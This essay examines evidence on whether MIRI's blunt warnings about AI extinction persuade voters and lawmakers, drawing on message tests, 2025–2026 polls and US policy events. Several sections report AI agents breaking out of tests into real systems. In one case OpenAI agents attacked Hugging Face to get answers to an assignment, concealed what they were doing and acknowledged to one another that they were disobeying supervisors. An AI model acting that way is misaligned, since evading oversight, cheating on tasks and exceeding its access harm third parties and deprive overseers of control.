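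The change of heart is striking, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the accident alone, because Engagious gives no scores and changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the new version, Engagious admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanizing.

Even so, the result should worry anyone who relies on appeals to authority. Soares advises people to ask skeptics what they know that "the Nobel laureates and the lab heads" don't. Engagious found that citing lab heads failed with conservatives, whose support a lasting treaty would need, but it didn't test citing Nobel laureates.

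Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then moving to the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophe and specific regulations, in that order. The Center for AI Safety gives similar advice. But every group heard roughly that order, so the tests can't show that it works better than opening with extinction. Participants supported the six regulations in the first script whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaign for those regulations could therefore leave out extinction, but MIRI's campaign for a halt could not. Engagious did not test support for a halt, although most of the conservative men who worried that China would ignore American rules supported a binding international agreement.

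### Fear of extinction in the polls

Many more Americans now tell pollsters that they worry about extinction. In March 2025, 37% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. By the end of September 2026, 73% were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The two pollsters used different wording, so the real rise may be smaller or larger than 36 points. Two news reports from September 16, probably about the same poll, show how much wording matters. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes people as afraid, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see a moderate risk. A person can see a moderate risk without being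 afraid.

Poll results also depend on who is asked. Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction. About 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. At Soares's Harvard talk, 93% agreed before he spoke.

It is hard to credit MIRI with the rise because the September polls followed the Hugging Face attack and a series of warnings from inside the industry. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributes the fears in a Politico poll to AI leaders' statements that their technology could destroy humanity. Pollsters did not ask respondents where they had first heard the idea.

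Extinction is also seldom people's main fear about AI. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which fits what Hoes and Gilardi found two years earlier. Regardless of Soares's view of the tactic, a speaker who opens with AI-assisted terrorism starts with a danger that most listeners already find more believable than extinction.

### Would voters accept a ban?

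Survey answers about stopping AI depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in fall 2025. In its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have supported both, so many people who agree to a pause would also accept something less.

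Respondents in that survey rated extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power as the best reasons not to develop advanced AI. The message test, which ran two weeks later, seems to contradict this, probably because it asked a different question. The Future of Life Institute first explained what superhuman AI was, then asked for reasons not to build it, and extinction is an obvious answer. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would get people to sign something. A person can think extinction is the best argument and still be more likely to write to Congress about a daughter's job.

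The clearest evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group. In June 2026 the institute polled 1,007 likely voters, recruited through online panels, and asked about nearly the same idea in three ways.

| What voters considered | For stopping | Against stopping | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it | 82% agreed | 8% disagreed | 10% |
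| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban | 17% chose no regulation | 20% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% chose the ban | 66% chose standards | 13% |

Advocates of a halt can accurately report that 82% want superhuman AI delayed, and opponents that only 21% want a ban. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% of voters wanted smarter-than-human AI delayed but chose standards over a ban. They may think good standards would delay it.

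MIRI thinks standards would fail, and this is the point on which it most needs to persuade the public. Support for a ban falls by two-thirds when voters can choose standards instead, and the pollsters gave them no argument that standards would fail. Similarly, fewer people wanted to ban local data centers when they were offered rules as an alternative. Support for federal oversight, by contrast, stayed between 59% and 78% in all eight versions of the AI Policy Institute's question.

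MIRI's smaller request has more public support. In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents weren't told how the switch would work, so the result doesn't show support for the international chip controls MIRI has in mind. Only 55% supported coordinating standards with allies, and a treaty would require much more than that.

Polls from the fall of 2026 are consistent with the earlier evidence. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans who want AI development slowed but not stopped. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just before the midterm elections, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.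 Some of those voters may have understood the term as the Trump administration uses it, to mean all AI, and been objecting to chatbots.

Fewer Americans support a permanent ban. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. MIRI isn't asking for a permanent ban, but a voter who hears only the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could easily think it is.

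### Fear, hope and stated odds

How people respond to a frightening message may depend on whether they think they can do anything about it. The newcomer who debated the PauseAI organizer thought that ordinary people would respond to a post about AI risk, then lose heart because they saw no way to influence the outcome. The newcomer had felt the same about pandemics, and compared extinction by AI to one's own death, which people accept and then ignore. A PauseAI volunteer replied that, despite being bad at organizing, they had started a local chapter and had some effect on their representative's office.

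MacAskill similarly feared defeatism, but none of the studies separates the effect of frightening people from the effect of offering a remedy. Engagious always ended with regulations that people could support, while Hoes and Gilardi's headlines didn't suggest anything people could do. Testing whether hopelessness is the problem would require giving the same warning with and without a believable way to act on it.

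The studies provide even less evidence on how stated odds affect persuasion, though Yudkowsky and Soares's critics complain about their certainty more than anything else. No study compared people told that the danger was 10% with people told it was 95%. Sounding too unsure may also backfire, because people may ignore a warning about an unlikely danger or take it for a trick. One commenter on Soares's essay found that second reaction common in the comments on Substack posts critical of effective altruism, so a low number can also make people trust a speaker less, at least if they already dislike the movement.

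### Does an extreme group help the moderates?

MIRI's message may also change how the public sees its allies. The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate groups when a more extreme group is also active. A call for a worldwide halt may make mandatory testing look reasonable, or it may lead people to group everyone who fears AI together and dismiss them all.

In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter who works on alignment at OpenAI argued that radicals often hurt their own causes, as with animal rights and climate change, and can delay victories that people later credit to them. The commenter who wanted to shame AI researchers replied to critics by citing successful campaigns that had stigmatized what they opposed, including those against slavery and landmines. Both commenters picked examples that suited their case. Most successful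 movements have had both radicals and moderates, so a list of victories can't show which of them helped.

A separate danger is that a fringe turns violent. In its article on "normies", Transformer discusses an attack that AI safety insiders condemned and some other opponents of AI celebrated. The article suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable after a technical community warned of extinction without first building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into politics. That is speculation about one event, and people also attack executives in industries that nobody accuses of threatening humanity.

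The AI Policy Institute's results don't test the flank effect, even though it offered voters both a ban and a moderate policy of standards. Standards won 78% against no regulation and 66% against a ban. Voters were choosing between different pairs, so the 12-point gap doesn't show that the idea of a ban reduced support for standards. A test would ask everyone the same question about standards, after half of them had heard MIRI call for a halt.

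### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would be fairly simple. One speaker would present the same argument and the same demand for a halt to three randomly chosen groups, changing only the stated chance that superintelligence kills everyone, from 10% to 50% to 95%. A fourth group would hear the speaker open with bioweapons or jobs and make the same demand, which would directly test a more moderate message. Since no honest speaker holds all these views, an actor could read the scripts, and the researchers could tell participants so at the end.

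Afterward, participants would say whether they believed the speaker, whether they trusted the speaker, and whether they preferred a halt over mandatory standards. They would also get a chance to write to their representative on the spot, because actions are better evidence than stated intentions.

The researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or 6,240 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. If a third of the participants didn't return for a later survey, the researchers would have to start with about 9,400, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

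Legislative staff matter more to MIRI's plan but would be much harder to recruit. With 100 staff members in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Some claims in this dispute do imply an effect that large. If a blunt warning gets a speaker dismissed as a crank, as MIRI's advisers feared, trust should fall by at least 20 points.

The later survey, perhaps after three months, would test Duleba's bet that a reputation for straight talk outlasts any early discomfort. If she is right, staff who heard the 95% version might trust the speaker less than other staff do on the day they hear it, but more in the later survey.

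## What moved policymakers in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has run an experiment on how blunt warnings about AI affect officials. But American politicians heard many such warnings in 2025 and 2026, and some of them changed what they said and did. The order of events gives some evidence about why they did.

### A slow start

In mid-2025, while advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were circulating, members of Congress praised it to MIRI in private but not in public. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held the book up at a hearing.

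That was one member of Congress, and it was not clear that talk of extinction was spreading. In March, Soares was the guest on *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research center. The introduction describes the open letters and draft bills of a few years before, then adds, "And then: we moved on." That seems to conflict with MIRI's report three months earlier that news coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence.

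That month Soares also spoke at the San Francisco march that called on AI companies to pause if their rivals did. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, about 200 people came, making it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier protests had drawn closer to 25.

Senator Bernie Sanders acted sooner than most of his colleagues. In February, after meeting tech leaders in California, he told an audience at Stanford that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*). On April 29 he brought American and Chinese researchers together for a panel on AI as a danger to humanity's existence (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). Twelve days later, as Donald Trump prepared to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Sanders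 asked them to make progress toward "a treaty to ban superintelligence" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Such a treaty is close to MIRI's main demand, and Sanders called for it before the summer's news of AI agents escaping from tests alarmed many of his colleagues.

### Hacking, breakouts and a letter

Anthropic first shocked Washington in April, when it announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in AI policy to that announcement. He writes that the shift was most noticeable among senior Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In June the administration banned the export of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic suspended them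 for all users. Several lawmakers told a reporter that the ban shocked them, according to Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026).

Then AI systems began hacking without instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Meta had a similar breakout. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to an assignment. They hid what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

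The agents' eerie messages made the story vivid. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational". These messages show software coordinating against its instructions, though the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The press release also says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach.

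In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By September there were more than 1,300 signatories. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the letter, because it asked for the means to slow down and not for a stop. That makes the request more like MIRI's "off switch" than its halt.

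### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had researched how to train AI models for three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's staff had but felt trapped in a race that they thought less careful developers would otherwise win. Euronews (2026) quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

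His most quoted claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. His evidence concerned his colleagues' beliefs rather than any specific wrongdoing, and they could confirm or deny it.

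Anthropic researchers confirmed Coxon's account within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

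Hubinger's estimate could be far below Soares's, but stating it publicly fits Soares's definition of candor. Hubinger also worked at MIRI around 2020.

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, though some reports mistook views for people.

Politicians reacted quickly. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Courtney Rozen of Reuters found the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Democrats led it, but lawmakers from both parties who do not often push hard on AI joined in. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament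 proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

Cruz's "scary as hell" remark was the most surprising, because he had argued that regulation would put the United States behind China and had tried to stop the states from regulating AI. He lost that fight 99–1, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). But he had changed his mind less than the remark suggests. He said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so the bill did not begin with Coxon.

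The News International reports that the bill would let regulators require safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons and nuclear threats. Soares complains that people bring up dangers like these instead of extinction. A senator can oppose fifty sets of state rules and support a single federal one without much inconsistency.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

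Lichtenberg counts at least five prominent resignations or group statements about safety from leading AI developers since 2023, and several came from people more senior than Coxon. The public paid far less attention to some of them.

| Warning | Best-known message | Had the breakouts become public? | Did most people oppose data centers? | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | No | No | 6.1 million |
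| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, September 2025 | "Everyone dies" | No | No | Not comparable |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | No | Opinion was turning | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | The government should support tools for pacing AI | Only just | Yes | Unknown |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Yes | Yes | Over 115 million |

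Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's. Sharma posted five months after the book came out but had fewer views than Leike, who posted 16 months before it. If the book had made the public much more willing to listen to insiders, Sharma should have benefited. One weak result isn't enough to rule that out, partly because his warning was vague.

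That vagueness is a point in favor of candor. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains about priorities at one company, while Coxon said that everyone might die soon. The bluntest of the insiders' messages in the table spread furthest.

But bluntness alone does not explain the response to Coxon in 2026, because he had other advantages. He posted after the breakouts, when data centers were already unpopular, and senior colleagues backed him within hours. Geoffrey Hinton, who is much better known, left Google in May 2023 to warn of catastrophe and put the odds at 10% to 20%. His warning made news around the world and people still referred to it years later, but it did not produce a rush of senators as Coxon's did.

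### What Washington did next

The excitement did not produce a law that autumn. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess running past the midterm elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On September 14 Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring an AI kill switch, Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators said none of these proposals was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

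Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

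Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). So the accord came with support for expanding the computing power that MIRI wants governments to restrict. Still, the White House began to follow up on the accord in early December, when its AI task force gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

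Congress had stronger proposals by then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The three do not include Cruz's bill or the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3. Of all these proposals, the ban comes closest to what MIRI wants.

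| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies check themselves and hire outside auditors | In effect, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations would evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, no formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | New bill |
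| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators would work inside companies; developers would be liable for some harm their models cause | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules in place | Announced in September |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The shift left the new version of the FRONTIER Act without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with Trahan in July.

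The three bills fall well short of MIRI's global halt. MONITOR would control when a company may release a model, which is too late in MIRI's view, because a superintelligence could act from inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face during a test. The SAFE AI Act would address part of this problem by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think the government could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

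The SAFE AI Act would let officials stop a company but would not require them to. They could issue emergency orders to do so almost at once, but most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, and it would not bind China.

Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and make it American policy to seek international agreements against it. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar). That is a much lower bar than MIRI's. But their pause on other advanced AI would end once a new agency had rules and a review process, while MIRI wants the halt to last until people know how to build such systems safely.

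Other governments were not moving toward a halt either. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Trump officials won unanimous Group of 20 support for guidelines that favor lighter regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

### More capable AI

If Bullock's account of the spring is right and AI's growing abilities changed politics, officials should have acted when those abilities jumped, and national security officials should have acted first. The export ban fits this well, since the administration acted two months after the Mythos announcement and cited cybersecurity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also says that recent developments in model capabilities are renewing attention to risk, although it describes a federal government still opposed to regulation. Shlegeris had given the same explanation for Washington's openness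 in 2025.

This could help explain September too. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, five days before Coxon posted, and OpenAI's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

But the officials who responded to Mythos were worried about hackers and foreign rivals. They did not need to believe that AI would kill everyone, and Trump plainly did not believe it. The administration stopped the export of two of the world's most advanced models over a danger much milder than extinction. This counts somewhat against Duleba's claim that policymakers will act strongly enough only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, though she was talking about a worldwide halt, which goes much further than an export ban.

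### The incidents

Politicians' own statements are often the best evidence of their reasons, and several cited the breakouts. In September Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI could wreak havoc on the country's cyber infrastructure. Sanders and Casar also presented their ban as a response to the summer's events. The Straits Times reports that even the White House accord includes protections against AI getting into systems without permission.

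The timing also fits. Lawmakers were already writing to OpenAI for information in the weeks before Coxon resigned. In August, Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, according to ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026).

Yet many of the people who cite the incidents already wanted to act. Sanders had asked for a treaty in May. Representative Nathaniel Moran responded to Coxon by saying that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI, but at an earlier hearing he had said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. For politicians like these, the breakouts were a reason to act faster and an argument for persuading others. Hawley and Blumenthal's doubts were also about hacking, a much smaller danger than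 the extinction MIRI warns of.

### Insiders

Abdul El-Sayed, then running for the US Senate in Michigan, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that most "tech geeks" don't resign because what they are building could end humanity (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). An insider's warning should carry extra weight with people who suspect that outsiders exaggerate, and its effect should come right away. The burst of statements in September fits this expectation.

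The earlier resignations fit this explanation less well, because Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, were insiders too. The News International argues that Hubinger made the difference, because lawmakers found it hard to dismiss an admission from inside a company that markets itself as focused on safety. This is plausible, since a company can call someone who quits disgruntled or mistaken, but Hubinger was still in charge of the relevant research.

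The July letter is the best test of whether the number of insiders matters. More than 1,100 insiders signed it, some more senior than Hubinger, and it also followed a breakout, but it did not draw a comparable response. Perhaps its request was too technical, or perhaps it came too early, when news of the breakouts was just coming out. Nobody can tell from one letter and one resignation which explanation is right.

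MIRI cannot easily copy the advantage Coxon and Hubinger had. Its staff have warned about superintelligence for two decades, so another warning from them surprises few people. A warning from Anthropic appears to go against the company's commercial interest. Some skeptics still call extinction talk industry hype, which may be why Coxon mentioned his unvested shares.

### Anger about data centers

Many Americans turned against the AI industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg reports that polls by several organizations found opinion on data centers moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their area, making it less popular than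 a nuclear plant.

If this explanation is right, state and local politicians should have moved first, starting in the spring, and they did. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict new data centers. They changed their minds more clearly than Cruz did, because they reversed a policy. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

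The movement against data centers could also turn out far more people than MIRI's allies could. A week after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people. More than a hundred spoke against a proposed data center, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water.

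A politician whose voters are angry about water and electricity bills can attack AI companies with little political risk, and this probably helped senators speak out two months before an election. But that anger does not explain why they talked about losing control of AI. The two causes can also conflict. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

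Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to unite local opponents of data centers with people who fear extinction from AI. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data center construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, and he named human survival among his reasons. The ban would give local opponents a break from construction and give people who fear extinction some leverage, but the two groups might split once a town had stopped its own data center.

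### Attention that feeds on itself

Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more believable when they hear it often, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often, whether or not it is true. In a related process, people see many others taking a side and reasonably decide that the crowd knows more than they do. Small accidents, such as which large account shares a post first, can determine which of several similar warnings spreads widely.

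A cascade should start suddenly and draw in people with little previous interest in the subject. That fits the enormous gap between Sharma's audience and Coxon's, and some of the new voices in Congress. A cascade should also fade when people find something else to repeat.

Congress's interest had not faded completely by December. MONITOR and the draft SAFE AI Act appeared almost three months after Coxon's post, and drafting a law takes much more commitment than posting on X. But Congress had other reasons to stay interested, including an election in which AI was a central issue. Some of the drafting also began before the cascade, as the July version of FRONTIER and Thune's work with Cruz show.

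### MIRI's groundwork

There is little sign that opinion in Washington shifted gradually from the fall of 2025, beginning with the people MIRI had reached. It should have if the simplest account of MIRI's influence were right, and people changed their minds after reading the book or meeting MIRI's staff. The question of why the subject had gone quiet came up on the podcast in March, and most of the public movement in Congress came after the breakouts.

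The politicians do not credit the book either. None of the lawmakers whom Rozen and Lichtenberg quote in September mentions it. Sanders and Casar, whose demand is most like MIRI's, justify their proposed ban by citing the breakouts, AI companies' own admissions, and the companies' broken promises to pause. Sherman came closest to publicly crediting the book by holding it up in a hearing room.

The people who credit the warnings with moving policymakers are advocates. The LessWrong post *today might be my last birthday* lists the endorsements of the book, Hinton's departure from Google and the 2023 statement on extinction among several things that make it easier to get governments to listen. The writer used to think that governments could not be sane enough to intervene, but no longer thinks so. This is useful testimony from someone who argues for intervention, but officials may see it differently.

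Politicians rarely say which book changed their minds, and MIRI could have influenced them indirectly. Hubinger once worked at MIRI. David Krueger, who spoke on Sanders's panel in April, had helped organize the march where Soares spoke in March. When people needed to explain the breakouts, they could also draw on ideas that MIRI had developed over twenty years and that were by then in a bestseller. None of these connections shows that MIRI changed a particular decision. Hubinger has formed his own view of the risk, much of it presumably from his work on real models, and Krueger is an AI researcher with his own reasons for alarm.

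Calling MIRI's work "groundwork" also makes its influence harder to test. If MIRI only prepared people to understand a shock, we should expect little visible effect before the shock, and a quiet spring in 2026 would not be evidence against its influence. The book would then have made the breakouts and Coxon's post matter more, but we couldn't see that from the timeline.

MIRI knows which members of Congress and staff praised the book privately in 2025. It could check whether those offices called for action sooner in the summer and fall of 2026 than other offices of the same party with similar committee assignments. A faster response would not prove that the book caused it, because some of these readers probably worried about AI before reading it. But if their offices were no faster, it would be hard to argue that the book had prepared them.
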